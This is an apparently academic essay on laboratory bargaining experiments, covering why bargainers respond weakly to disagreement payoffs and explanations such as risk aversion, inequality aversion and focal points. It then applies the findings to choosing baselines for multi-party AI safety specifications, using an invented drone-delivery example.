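| The opponent of a party with dominant power | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, −1 |

Anbarci and Feltovich's regressions pool data from stronger and weaker players, which averages out the difference between the last two rows. Their estimates with dominant power therefore cannot show which rule fits better.

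When neither player has dominant power, the two rules make different predictions, and neither fits the agreements. In both Aberdeen games, the combined effect was between the 0 that deal-me-out predicts and the 1 that split-the-difference predicts, and the confidence intervals exclude both values. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) also found responses between the two predictions.

Navarro and Veszteg's regression supports the same conclusion, though its estimates are closer to what deal-me-out predicts. In problems where both parties could gain from equal earnings, an extra hen in a party's own disagreement payoff raised its share by 0.07 hens, and an extra hen in the opponent's lowered it by 0.09. The effects were larger in the version with tokens, at 0.22 and 0.21. All four estimates differ significantly from zero.

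To tell the rules apart under dominant power, a researcher would have to estimate the slopes separately for the stronger and weaker parties. If deal-me-out is right, the stronger party's share should rise by nearly a pound for each extra pound in its own disagreement payoff and barely change with the opponent's. Navarro and Veszteg's data can't be used for this test. In all five problems where equality would have cost someone money, the two disagreement payoffs added up to 120 hens, so one always rose as the other fell, and a regression can't separate the effect of a party's own payoff from the effect of its opponent's.

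The Aberdeen data are better suited to comparing the rules, since each player's disagreement payoff depended on their own work. Anbarci and Feltovich mention an unpublished regression using only the cases where one player had dominant power, but it would distinguish the rules only if it allowed different slopes for stronger and weaker players. Only 105 pairs had a player with dominant power, and some of those never agreed, so the estimates might be imprecise. A simpler test would be to calculate the stronger players' average share of the surplus in the agreements those pairs did reach.

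## Why do bargainers respond less than the theory predicts?

A good explanation has to fit three results. Bargainers respond to disagreement payoffs, but usually by less than theory predicts. They respond more when they can make repeated proposals than when each makes a single demand. They also respond more when an equal split would cost one of them money. In Aberdeen, the combined effect was 0.25 in the demand game when an equal split was profitable for both, and 0.87 in unstructured bargaining when it wasn't.

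Nearly every explanation that economists have proposed can account for a weak response, but fewer can explain why the size of the response depends on the game and on whether an equal split would leave both bargainers better off than no agreement.

### Risk aversion

Standard models of risk aversion can't explain the weak response. Anbarci and Feltovich showed in 2013 that the combined effect of the two disagreement payoffs is never below 1 in these models, even though a cautious bargainer might settle for a safe half of the cake.

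Take constant absolute risk aversion first. We can write Ann's utility from $x$ pounds as $1 - e^{-ax}$, where a larger $a$ means more aversion to risk. Her gain in utility from a deal is

$$u(x_1)-u(d_1) = e^{-a d_1}\left(1-e^{-a(x_1-d_1)}\right).$$

The first factor doesn't depend on the agreement, so it multiplies the whole Nash product by a constant and doesn't change which agreement maximises it. The second factor depends only on how many pounds Ann gains. The same is true for Ben, so how they divide the surplus depends only on its size. If an extra pound of surplus brings Ann $g'$ pounds, the own effect is $1-g'$ and the opponent effect is $-g'$. Their sizes add to 1, as they did for the tough negotiator who always took 70% of the surplus.

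Under constant relative risk aversion, people become more willing to take a given gamble in pounds as they get richer. A better disagreement payoff then makes a bargainer bolder as well as better placed. To see what this does, note that at the Nash solution an extra pound would raise both parties' utility gains by the same proportion:

$$\frac{u_1'(x_1)}{u_1(x_1)-u_1(d_1)} = \frac{u_2'(x_2)}{u_2(x_2)-u_2(d_2)}.$$

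Differentiating this condition shows that the combined effect is at least 1 if, for each party,

$$u'(d)-u'(x) \ \ge\ A(x)\,[u(x)-u(d)],$$

where $A(x) = -u''(x)/u'(x)$ measures aversion to a gamble of fixed size. The left side is the integral of $A(t)u'(t)$ from $d$ to $x$, and the right side is the same integral with $A(t)$ replaced by its value at $x$. If $A$ is constant, the two sides are equal. If $A$ falls as people get richer, the left side is larger.

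Suppose Ann and Ben both have square-root utility and bargain over £10. If Ann's disagreement payoff rises from £4 to £5 and Ben's falls from £2 to £1, Ann's predicted share rises from about £6.06 to £7.14, which is more than the £1 rise in her disagreement payoff. Risk aversion could explain a weak response only if people became less willing to take a given gamble as they got richer, and economists usually assume the opposite.

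### Mistakes

Another possibility is that people know what they want but often choose badly. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's quantal-response equilibrium, from 1995, is the standard model of this. Players don't always choose the best option, but they choose better options more often. In the usual version, the probability of making demand $x$ is

$$P(x) = \frac{e^{\lambda E(x)}}{\sum_{y} e^{\lambda E(y)}},$$

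where $E(x)$ is the demand's expected payoff and $\lambda$ measures precision. If $\lambda$ is zero, every demand is equally likely. As $\lambda$ grows, players come closer to always choosing the best one. Each player also expects the other to make mistakes, and predicts correctly how often the other will make each demand.

Players' mistakes could explain the weak response. If two players picked demands between nothing and £10 at random, each would ask for £5 on average, whatever their disagreement payoffs were, so the combined effect would be 0. If they made no mistakes and settled on the Nash split, it would be 1. Players who make some mistakes but don't choose entirely at random might produce the average effect observed.

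When Anbarci and Feltovich applied the model to their 2013 data, they found that it had "at best, mixed success". Any account based on random error has trouble explaining how often people choose exactly half. When neither player had dominant bargaining power, about a third of outcomes in both Aberdeen games were equal splits. Asking for £4.99 instead of £5 costs a player at most a penny, so the model predicts that the two demands will be almost equally common. For £5 to be ten times as common as £4.99, $\lambda$ would have to be at least 230 per pound, and players that precise would almost never make a mistake that cost them 5p.

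The weak response also persisted after practice in the 2013 study. Haste is an unlikely cause too. Anbarci and Feltovich cite an experiment by Karagözoğlu and Kocher that compared a 90-second deadline with a ten-minute one. The shorter deadline mainly affected how often pairs failed to agree and how many agreed at the last moment, while the agreed divisions were much the same.

### Dislike of inequality

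People may care about how their earnings compare with the other player's. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple utility function for this in 1999:

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j,\,0).$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is how much person $i$ minds each pound they are behind, and $\beta_i$ is how much they mind each pound they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

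The Nash solution with this function predicts a full response to disagreement payoffs, even though such people might seem likely to respond less. Consider a case where Ann has the better disagreement payoff and also gets more than half in the deal. Moving a pound from Ben to Ann in the deal raises her utility by $1-2\beta$ and lowers his by $1+2\alpha$. Moving a pound of disagreement payoff from Ben to Ann changes their utilities without a deal by the same amounts. Doing both therefore leaves each party's gain from the deal unchanged. So when a pound of disagreement payoff moves to Ann, a pound of the division moves with it, and the combined effect is 1.

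The exception is the equal split. Ann loses some of the pleasure of every pound that puts her further ahead, and Ben resists every such pound more strongly, starting with the first. When the disagreement payoffs aren't very different, the Nash solution therefore stays at exactly half and the combined effect is 0. Solving for the maximum, with $\beta$ below one half, gives

$$x_1 = \frac{M+d_1-d_2}{2} - \frac{S}{4}\left(\frac{1}{1-2\beta}-\frac{1}{1+2\alpha}\right),$$

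or half the cake if the formula gives less than half. The first term is the ordinary Nash solution, and the second is a concession to Ben that depends on the surplus, $S$, but not on the gap between the disagreement payoffs.

We can get a partial response by assuming that discomfort grows faster than the inequality causing it. Suppose Ann is selfish, and Ben's discomfort is $k$ times the square of how far he is behind her, in pounds. With $k = 0.1$, being £1 behind bothers him as much as losing 10p, and being £3 behind bothers him as much as losing 90p. A very small gap hardly bothers him, so he doesn't insist on exact equality, but he resists harder as the gap widens.

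Let Ann's share be $M/2 + t$, and let the disagreement payoffs differ by $2h$. Ann gains $S/2 + t - h$ from the deal, and Ben gains $S/2 - t + h + 4k(h^2 - t^2)$. When the gap is small, the product of the two is largest at approximately

$$t = \frac{h}{1+2kS}.$$

With $k=0.1$ and a surplus of £5, the combined effect starts at 0.5. The table shows Ann's share of £10 in the three cases. The middle column uses $\alpha = 1/2$ for Ben and $\beta = 1/6$ for Ann, so she concedes a quarter of the surplus.

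| Disagreement payoffs (Ann, Ben) | Both selfish | Fehr-Schmidt utility | Ben's discomfort grows with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2.50, £2.50 | £5.00 | £5.00 | £5.00 |
| £3.00, £2.00 | £5.50 | £5.00 | £5.28 |
| £3.50, £1.50 | £6.00 | £5.00 | £5.61 |
| £4.00, £1.00 | £6.50 | £5.25 | £5.98 |
| £4.50, £0.50 | £7.00 | £5.75 | £6.38 |

Anbarci and Feltovich concluded in 2013 that a simple model of concern for others could explain their main results. Neither version in the table explains all the results alone. The squared version doesn't predict so many exactly equal splits, and the Fehr-Schmidt version doesn't predict a partial response within a pair. But people differ, and if some pairs stayed at half while others moved pound for pound, the average response would be partial and many splits would be equal.

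A dislike of inequality can also partly explain why bargainers respond more strongly when one of them has dominant bargaining power. In the last column, the combined effect rises from 0.5 to about 0.8 as the gap between the disagreement payoffs widens, and that gap tends to be large when one player has dominant power.

The best evidence that tastes matter comes from the ultimatum game in Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues' experiment, where the response was 55% even though responders didn't have to guess anyone else's choice. Under Fehr-Schmidt utility, a responder who would be behind with or without a deal raises their minimum by $(1+\alpha)/(1+2\alpha)$ for each extra pound of disagreement payoff, where $\alpha$ measures their dislike of being behind. An increase of 55p would require an $\alpha$ of 4.5, which is very strong. If the responder would be ahead without a deal, an $\alpha$ of about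 0.4 is enough.

### Can tastes depend on the game?

Anbarci and Feltovich concluded that people's dislike of inequality is "at best only part of the explanation". In Aberdeen, bargainers without dominant power responded far more in unstructured bargaining than in the demand game, and the researchers could see no plausible reason for that dislike to change with the procedure.

Risk dominance in the demand game and Nash's solution in unstructured bargaining maximise the same product, whatever the players' utility functions are. So if tastes alone explained the shortfall and the standard theory were otherwise right, players would respond equally in both games. But switching to unstructured bargaining removed more than half of the shortfall, and a fixed taste can't account for that part.

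Other experiments suggest that the availability of an equal split affects people's choices even when their payoffs stay the same. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 2003 study by Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, in which proposers had only two possible demands. Responders rejected a demand for 80% of the cake much more often when the other possible demand was 50% than when it was 20%, 100% or also 80%. Accepting or rejecting the 80% demand had the same monetary consequences in every case, so a utility function based only on final earnings predicts the same rejection rate.

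In a 2014 experiment by Levati, Nicholas and Rai, people ranked possible divisions. Models of concern for others usually imply that a person has a favourite division and likes other divisions less the further they are from it. When an equal split was available, people were much more likely to give rankings that didn't fit this pattern. For example, someone might most want to keep 80% but rank an equal split above keeping 60%.

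### Why half is the safe thing to ask for

Two people who can't talk may still reach an agreement if something about the situation makes one outcome stand out to both. Thomas Schelling called such an outcome a focal point in 1960. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng explain in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (2022) that he thought rational players could use their shared knowledge of "incidental details" to coordinate. Such details tend to work less well when the players want different outcomes, but an equal split is unusually easy to think of. Anbarci and Feltovich note that bargainers in identical positions overwhelmingly split equally, and that the equal split still has a strong pull when positions differ somewhat. They cite comparisons going back to Nydegger and Owen's 1974 test of Nash's axioms.

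A selfish player in the demand game may ask for half simply because asking for more might lose the deal. In the earlier £5 example, the favoured player had to be more than 40% sure that the other would settle for the Nash split before it paid to ask for it. If Ann has the better disagreement payoff, the general form of that threshold is

$$1 - \frac{d_1-d_2}{S}.$$

Suppose Ann and another player are dividing £10, and Ann has the higher disagreement payoff. She can propose an equal split, which we assume the other player is certain to accept, or she can demand what the theory predicts, which is her disagreement payoff plus half of what remains after subtracting both players' disagreement payoffs. With disagreement payoffs of £3 and £2, the higher demand gives her more on average only if the chance of acceptance is above 80%. This threshold falls to 40% with £4 and £1, and to 20% with £4.50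 and £0.50, so Ann has less reason to settle for an equal split as her advantage grows.

Once Ann's disagreement payoff is more than half the cake, her threshold falls below zero. Asking for half would leave her worse off than not agreeing, so she never asks for it, whatever she expects Ben to do. Ben can work this out, so he has no reason to ask for half either, and the equal split disappears even if neither player's tastes change.

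Asking for more is also much less risky when bargainers can make several proposals. Suppose the disagreement payoffs are £4 for Ann and £1 for Ben, and Ann proposes £6.50 for herself. Suppose also that if Ben refuses, they still agree on £5 each nine times out of ten, and otherwise reach no deal. Ann then gets £4.90 on average after a refusal, so the proposal is better for her than a certain £5 if Ben has more than about a 6% chance of accepting. In the demand game, that chance had to be more than 40%.

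Fear of a clash is consistent with both the difference between the games and the effect of dominant bargaining power. Anbarci and Feltovich mention that a simple focal-point model in an earlier version of their paper could explain their main results and the higher rate of agreement in the unstructured game.

Bargainers still respond less than the theory predicts when bargaining is unstructured. Fear of a clash explains less of this shortfall, because it doesn't give the opponent a reason to hold out for a share closer to half.

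### Bargaining over lottery tickets

An early series of experiments helps show what kind of equality attracts people. Roth's *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (1986) describes one that he ran with Michael Malouf in 1979. Subjects bargained over lottery tickets instead of money. Someone who got 70% of the tickets had a 70% chance of winning their own cash prize, which could be larger or smaller than the other player's.

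This design removes the effect of risk aversion, because a player can only win the prize or not win it, and more tickets always mean a better chance. Nash's solution gives each player half the tickets, regardless of the prizes. Agreements clustered tightly around half when the prizes were equal or when the players knew only their own prize. When both players knew that the prizes were unequal, many agreements were still at half the tickets, but a second cluster gave both players the same expected winnings.

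In a 1982 experiment by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan, two players divided lottery tickets that set each player's chance of winning their own prize, $20 for one and $5 for the other. If the $20 player gets 20% of the tickets and the $5 player gets 80%, each can expect $4. Agreements clustered around this split only when the $5 player knew both prizes. When only the $20 player knew both, agreements clustered around an equal split of the tickets. So the 20/80 cluster doesn't seem to come from $20 players' discomfort at being ahead, since they could have given up tickets without being asked. It depended on the $5 player knowing enough to object to an equal split.

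The complaint didn't raise the $5 players' overall earnings, though. When they knew both prizes, they got better terms, but more of their negotiations ended without agreement, and the two effects cancelled out. Disagreement was most common, at 33%, when only the $5 player knew both prizes and didn't realize that the $20 player lacked this information. The $5 player could then mistake the $20 player's honest doubts about the $5 prize for a bargaining trick.

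Two separate clusters of agreements are easier to explain by focal points than by a smoothly growing dislike of inequality, because such a dislike should lead to compromises between the clusters. But a pair of equal numbers isn't enough to create a focal point. In a 1981 experiment, Roth, Malouf and Murnighan described the prizes in terms of an artificial commodity. Information about the commodity gave players the same strategic possibilities as information about money, but it did not affect the agreements in the same way. Roth interpreted this to mean that players share a sense of which bargaining positions are credible. Ideas of fairness could then matter even if people don't sacrifice money for them directly, because these ideas may determine which splits each player expects the other to insist on. Anbarci and Feltovich suggest a similar indirect role for concern about others.

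### Learning what is fair

If expectations matter this much, then experience in a game should change what people agree to, and perhaps what they consider fair. Binmore, Swierzbinski, Hsu and Proulx tested this in 1993. They trained each group of subjects to use one of four bargaining solutions, then let them keep playing for a long period.

In the long run, the median subject behaved almost as if maximising their own earnings, often to within a fraction of a penny. The groups didn't all reach the same outcome. When the experimenters asked afterwards what would be fair, the outcome a group had reached predicted the median subject's answer very well.

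This is hard to reconcile with a fixed idea of fairness that people bring to every game. But the subjects were asked after the game, when they could easily justify what they had just done. The experiment also doesn't explain why untrained people start out so strongly expecting half. They may have learned to expect it outside the laboratory, from years of dividing bills and cakes with people in a similar position.

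In *When Norms are Abandoned*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Pham, Jiang and Kamijo (2025) asked 114 students to choose a rule for dividing a sum of money before they knew how strong their bargaining position would be. A task then determined who got the larger endowment. Each student's endowment was both their contribution to the sum and their disagreement payoff. In the first stage, 40% chose equal gains over their disagreement payoffs, 35% chose division in proportion to contributions, and 25% chose equal division.

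When two people who had chosen the same rule met, they could apply it, or either could insist on bargaining. Bargaining could end without a deal, and 74% of individuals stuck to their rule. The table shows the percentage who abandoned it, by endowment in yen.

| Rule chosen | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 36% | 67% |
| Equal gains | 33% | 17% | 22% | 28% | 24% | 28% |
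| Proportional division | 90% | 66% | 35% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

People rarely gave up a rule that favoured them. All 20 pairs that abandoned equal division did so because the larger contributor wanted to bargain, and 42 of the 43 pairs that abandoned proportional division did so because the smaller contributor wanted to. Many subjects supported equal division only until it cost them too much. Subjects abandoned their rule 35% of the time when unstructured bargaining would follow and 20% of the time when a demand game without communication would, perhaps because unstructured bargaining gave them a better chance of reaching another deal.

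Equal gains was the closest of the three rules to 46% of demands and 52% of unstructured agreements, but this is only limited support for Nash's solution. Equal gains was always between the other two rules, so any compromise between them was likely to count in its favour, and Galeotti and colleagues had already found that bargainers are drawn to compromises. The instructions also explained all three rules in detail, which could have made equal gains a focal point. And because the endowments were contributions as well as fallbacks, subjects may have been returning what each person had put in.

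### An experiment to separate tastes from focal points

The evidence favours focal points and strategic uncertainty as the main reason for the very weak response in the demand game. This explanation predicts a stronger response when players can make repeated proposals and when half the cake is no longer profitable for one player, without assuming that their preferences change. Dislike of getting less than the other player probably also contributes, since responders in the ultimatum game reject low offers even though they have nobody to coordinate with. How much it contributes in unstructured bargaining is still unclear, because the equal split is both the fairest-looking outcome and the most obvious one.

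Anbarci and Feltovich propose an experiment that would distinguish between these explanations. The experimenter would give Ann £4 and Ben £1 of the £10 immediately and let them bargain over the other £5, instead of telling them that they will get £4 and £1 if they fail to agree on how to divide the £10. Their final earnings could be the same as before, except that Ann could no longer agree to end up with less than £4.

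If people dislike unequal final earnings, paying them early shouldn't make much difference. With the Fehr-Schmidt values used earlier, Ann would take only £1.25 of the £5, for a total of £5.25. If people instead look for the obvious way to divide the remaining money, each will take £2.50 and Ann will end up with £6.50, the full response that theory predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich expect divisions to cluster around the equal split of the remainder.

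That result would still leave some doubt, because a person who dislikes inequality might compare only what each player takes from the £5 and ignore the earlier payments. The experimenter could therefore add a version of the ordinary demand game in which subjects know they are playing against a computer. The computer would draw its demands from those that people had made in the same position, and nobody would receive its winnings. Ann would face the same risk of a clash as before, but there would be no other person for her to be ahead of or behind. If she still asked for about half, the risk of a clash would be enough to explain her caution. If she asked for more than she did against a person, the difference would estimate how much the other player's earnings, or opinion of her, had reduced her demand. The experimenter should also put subjects in Ben's position, since Roth and Murnighan's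 results suggest that the player who would be behind is the one who insists on equality.

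## What does a baseline do in an AI safety specification that combines several parties' preferences?

Unlike the subjects in the bargaining experiments, people negotiating over what an AI system is allowed to do must first settle what counts as having no agreement. They may disagree about this baseline as much as about the deal itself.

### Specifications that a machine can check

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone can't give high confidence that a powerful AI system is safe, because testers may miss the inputs that make it dangerous. They propose to prove that a system is safe, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including how uncertain those effects are. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier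 then proves that the system meets the specification, or at least puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. For a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, the specification might rule out sequences that could help make a pathogen, and the world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease.

Formally, a specification gives a score between 0 and 1 to each combination of a world model and a policy, the rule the system uses to choose its actions. The verifier computes or estimates this score, and the system passes if the score is in a permitted range. A correct proof therefore shows only that the system meets this specification. If the specification gives the neighbours of a power station too little protection, a system can pass and still treat them badly.

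Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to express society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally reached through "collective deliberation". They also expect proofs to help parties who don't trust each other, since each can check the proof, much as states check one another's compliance with nuclear treaties. But the parties must agree on a specification before they have a proof to check.

### How much of this exists?

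*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper, sets out a research agenda. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has backed a similar programme, *Safeguarded AI*, with £59 million. One open problem in the programme's 2024 call was which "quantitative bargaining solutions" could best handle irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, preferences and tolerance of risk. ARIA then funded six teams to study how specifications and verification could reflect society's values, a much broader topic than bargaining.

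The programme has since changed direction. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, its director described stopping the selection of a team to develop a general-purpose workflow, because many of the capabilities now seemed likely to arrive anyway. In May 2026, ARIA revised its plan to focus on tools and cybersecurity. The main product in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* is an open-source toolkit that AI agents would use to produce formally verified work. Such tools should make it easier to write specifications and check systems against them, but they don't determine whose preferences a specification should include. In the published plans, bargaining over specifications is still a research question.

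A prototype from urban planning illustrates how early this work is. In *Negotiative Alignment*, Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025) propose that AI systems should preserve disagreements between groups and use a rule such as Nash's to find compromises. They studied how 35 Montreal residents judged public spaces, then tried their method on six groups' ratings of how inclusive one street was. The plain average was 2.07 out of 4, and the method produced 2.22. Participants had settled on 2.6 when they discussed the street together.

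The 2.22 is a weighted average that gives the most dissenting group a third of the total weight, so it doesn't use a disagreement point. Mushkani and colleagues also warn that straightforward Nash bargaining assumes the parties bargain on equal terms, but they observed inequalities among residents.

### Why a product needs a baseline and a sum doesn't

Suppose several parties have to choose one option from a list. Write $u_i$ for what party $i$ gets from an option and $d_i$ for that party's baseline. Adding up everyone's gains gives

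$$\sum_i (u_i-d_i)=\sum_i u_i-\sum_i d_i.$$

When a rule adds up the parties' gains over their baselines, the baselines lower every option's total by the same amount, so the ranking of the options is the same wherever we set them. A Nash-type rule multiplies the gains, so changing the baselines can change the ranking.

Suppose one party gains 1 unit over its baseline and another gains 4. An extra tenth of a unit for the first party raises the product of their gains by 10%, while the same amount for the second raises it by 2.5%. The rule therefore gives priority to whoever has gained least. If we lower the first party's baseline by 3 units, both parties have gained 4, and the first loses its priority even though nobody's outcome has changed.

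A formal specification also has to state separately that no party may end up below its baseline. If two parties each lose 2 units, the product of the changes is 4, the same as when each gains 2, so a program that only maximised the product could pick an option that hurts both.

A sum avoids these problems but, unlike the Nash rule, it needs a common scale. If we double the numbers that represent one party's utility, that party counts twice as much. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the main theoretical argument for adding utilities, a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi. If each person and the AI system satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk, and the system prefers one option to another whenever everybody does, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, but these mean little until we know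 how to compare one person's units of utility with another's.

One could try to make the units comparable by rescaling each party's utility, for instance so that all have the same variance. Treutlein objects that the resulting compromise can leave some parties worse off than if they had not taken part. Checking for this requires knowing what those parties would have had without the compromise, so a baseline is still needed.

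Even a specification that concerns only one person can contain a baseline. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm that uses a "default utility", meaning what is normal or expected in the context. Whoever writes the specification has to supply this default. An event harms someone if it leaves them below the default and a different event would have left them better off. If a chatbot's medical advice leaves a patient at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and better advice would have left them at 0.8, the advice was harmful with a default of 0.7 but not with a default of 0.5.

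### One deal, two baselines

In an invented example, a developer wants to fly AI-controlled delivery drones over a residential district. The specification will limit noise, routes and the risk of accidents. Stricter limits are better for the residents and worse for the developer, and the two sides can divide 10 units of benefit any way they like by choosing the limits.

Without the drones, the residents would have 3 units because their streets would stay quiet, and the developer would have 1 from using its equipment elsewhere. If no deployment is the baseline, the surplus is 6 units, and the Nash rule splits it equally, so the residents end up with 6 and the developer with 4.

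Now suppose that present rules let the developer fly almost without restriction. The residents would then have 1 unit and the developer 5. If the baseline is deployment under present rules, the surplus is 4 units, so the residents get 3 and the developer gets 7.

The residents' share has halved, although the drones, the district and the possible agreements are the same. They lose 1 unit because their own baseline is lower and 2 because the developer's is higher. The developer can object to the first result, 6 for the residents and 4 for itself, because it could get 5 under present rules. The residents can object to the second, 3 for them and 7 for the developer, because it leaves them with only what they would have had without any drones and gives the developer the whole gain from the technology.

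A verifier can't settle this dispute, because engineers could write a specification that guarantees the residents 6 units or one that guarantees them 3, and prove that a suitable system meets whichever one they wrote.

### Four baselines that describe a situation

The present situation is the easiest baseline to measure, and everyone can check claims about it. But it depends on when the parties start to negotiate. Before the drones fly, the present situation is no deployment, and the residents get 6. If the developer launches first and negotiates afterwards, the present situation is deployment under present rules, and the residents get 3. The developer therefore has a reason to launch before negotiating. The parties could remove this incentive by using the situation on a fixed date before the launch as the baseline, but they would also accept whatever was unfair on that date.

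A baseline of no deployment suits a safety specification because it makes the test whether the people who bear the risk are better off with the system than without it. It also fits the view of Dalrymple and colleagues that developers of sufficiently risky systems should have to show that those systems are safe. This baseline is less convincing if the parties couldn't have prevented deployment, for example because a competitor would have offered the same service.

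The baseline becomes harder to estimate over time. Once a hospital has reorganised itself around a diagnostic system, nobody can observe how the hospital would have worked if it had never bought one. Switching the system off wouldn't show this, because the hospital would no longer have its old way of working.

If the developer is free to deploy without an agreement, deployment under existing rules is the best forecast of what will happen if talks fail. What the developer would get from it is then a disagreement payoff in the strict sense, and the developer has little reason to accept less. But legislators may have written those rules before anyone thought of such systems. In that case, the baseline credits the developer with the value of imposing noise and risk that nobody decided to allow.

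The remaining candidate is each party's best alternative, which is appealing because nobody would knowingly sign a deal worth less than that. Suppose the residents claim the 3 units they would have without drones, and the developer claims the 5 it would have under present rules. The Nash rule then gives the residents 4 units and the developer 6. But this baseline doesn't describe a possible situation, because the residents' claim assumes the drones don't fly and the developer's assumes they do. If present rules were worth 8 to the developer, the two claims would add up to 11, and no division of 10 units could satisfy both.

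Compatible alternatives can cause trouble too, because some are only outside options and others are impossible to verify.

### Two baselines that come from game theory

In a non-cooperative equilibrium, each party does what is best for itself, given what the others do. For AI, this might mean each party runs its own system for its own purposes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this arrangement loses little when the systems have little effect on anyone else.

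With Nash's threat point, from a 1953 paper, each party instead commits to a fallback action that strengthens its bargaining position. The Nash rule measures each party's gain relative to the combined result of those actions, and neither party could get a better deal by changing only its own action.

The two baselines can lead to very different agreements. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players get 3 each in the non-cooperative equilibrium. With that as the baseline, the Nash rule gives them 4 each. But the second player has another action that would leave it with 2 and the first player with −3. If it commits to taking that action when bargaining fails, the Nash rule gives 2.5 to the first player and 4.75 to the second. The second player never has to carry out the threat, and the first gets less than the 3 it would have had in the non-cooperative equilibrium.

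Nash defended the threat point with axioms, one of which is that a player can't benefit from losing some of its possible actions. The threat point may well be the right description of hard bargaining between parties who can commit to their threats. Treutlein doubts that people can do so credibly, and thinks that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion. Using the threat point in a safety specification has a further problem, because a developer could get better terms by becoming able to release something more dangerous.

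The equilibrium baseline doesn't reward threats, but it can fail when there are more than two parties. In Treutlein's example, three players get 5, 5 and 15 in equilibrium, but the first two can cooperate to get 8 each, which leaves the third with 5. Any agreement that gives all three at least their equilibrium payoffs leaves the first two with less than 8 each, so they would do better to break away together. The third player is like customers who benefit when two companies compete and lose out when the companies cooperate.

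Treutlein suggests a lower baseline for such cases. It is the most a party could secure for itself if the others formed the groups that were worst for that party, provided those groups acted efficiently for their own members and made no threats. In the example, this lowers the third player's baseline from 15 to 5.

### Do people like the compromises that the Nash rule picks?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American adults to pick the best compromise from three health proposals. Each proposal benefited three equal-sized groups, through improvements such as cheaper doctor visits or shorter waits for an appointment. In one example, a proposal made visits $101 cheaper for two groups and $1 cheaper for the third, while another made them $51 cheaper for everybody. The unequal proposal has the larger sum of savings, 203 against 153, but the equal one has the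 larger product, 132,651 against 10,201.

When the two rules disagreed and participants saw only the numbers, 54% of 216 answers matched the Nash product and 17% matched the sum. Among other participants, who also saw charts showing the proposals as areas, volumes or both, 67% to 76% of answers matched the Nash product and 11% to 18% matched the sum, depending on the chart. The charts seem to have helped people understand the task. Without them, only 42% chose the proposal that both rules favoured when the rules agreed, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

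In these scenarios, every improvement was 1, 51 or 101. Leaving ties aside, the two rules can then select different proposals only when one proposal gives all three groups 51 and another gives two groups 101 and the third group 1. People who like equality would therefore have chosen the same proposal as the Nash rule. A liking for equality can't easily explain all the results, though, because Moore and colleagues found the same tendency with random improvements between 1 and 101, where exactly equal proposals are rare. Participants also preferred the Nash rule's choice to the choice of a rule that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the sum.

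Moore and colleagues say they counted gains from zero. Every proposal was an improvement on current conditions, so the baseline is the present situation. They also describe the disagreement point as 1, because they used no smaller values, but their formula doesn't subtract it. Either way, all three groups had the same baseline, so the experiment doesn't show which compromise people would approve of if one group had a better fallback than the others.

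Changing the baseline by the same amount for everyone can still reverse the Nash rule's choice. Suppose visits will cost everyone $49 more if no proposal is adopted. Compared with that future, the unequal proposal brings gains of 150, 150 and 50, and the equal one brings gains of 100 each. The products are 1,125,000 and 1,000,000, so the Nash rule now picks the unequal proposal, which has the larger sum of gains under both baselines. The experiment doesn't show whether participants would also have changed their minds.

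### Agreement from a fair starting point

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend a contractualist approach, in which AI systems follow norms that the affected people have negotiated. They would not start with a formula for combining utilities. The norms depend on the system's role, so a self-driving car follows the rules of the road and an assistant avoids harmful language. People can agree on such norms without sharing a common scale for everything they value or trusting one developer to weigh everyone's preferences impartially. Self-interested parties also have a reason to accept norms that benefit all of them.

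This approach still needs a baseline, and the baseline itself has to be fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an agreement may be fair if everyone benefits relative to an "originally fair bargaining position". A party then can't justify its share just by pointing to the rules in force. In the drone example, the developer would have to show that its freedom to fly almost without restriction was itself fair to the residents. The Nash rule can't be used to show this, because it takes the 1 and the 5 as given.

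Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are drawn to a stricter test, under which each party should receive a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. Residents who never agreed to the noise could use this test to argue that the baseline should be no deployment. But a patient who needs medicine by drone could reasonably reject a baseline that lets residents refuse every flight. The test lets both argue about the baseline, but it doesn't produce the numbers that a formal specification needs.

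People may also fail to agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers could use norms that people would hypothetically accept, and that each party can run its own system when it barely affects outsiders. When one party's system can seriously harm others, they hope negotiators will at least agree on minimal safety standards. The drones are such a system. If the talks fail, the residents can't simply go their own way, because what the developer does without an agreement determines what they are left with.

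## What do the experiments imply for choosing the baseline of such a specification?

Even if the residents and the drone developer agree on a baseline, they still have to decide how much it should count. The Nash rule counts it in full, while deal-me-out treats it only as a floor. A designer who has read about the weak response in the laboratory might prefer something in between. With a weight $k$ between 0 and 1, the residents would get

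$$x_r = \frac{M + k\,(d_r - d_d)}{2},$$

where $M$ is the 10 units and $d_r$ and $d_d$ are the residents' and the developer's baselines. This $k$ is the combined effect from the experiments, except that the designer now chooses it instead of measuring it. The table shows what the residents get.

| Baselines (residents, developer) | Full weight (Nash) | Half weight | Floor only (deal-me-out) |
|---|---|---|---|
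| 3, 1 (no deployment) | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 1, 5 (present rules) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
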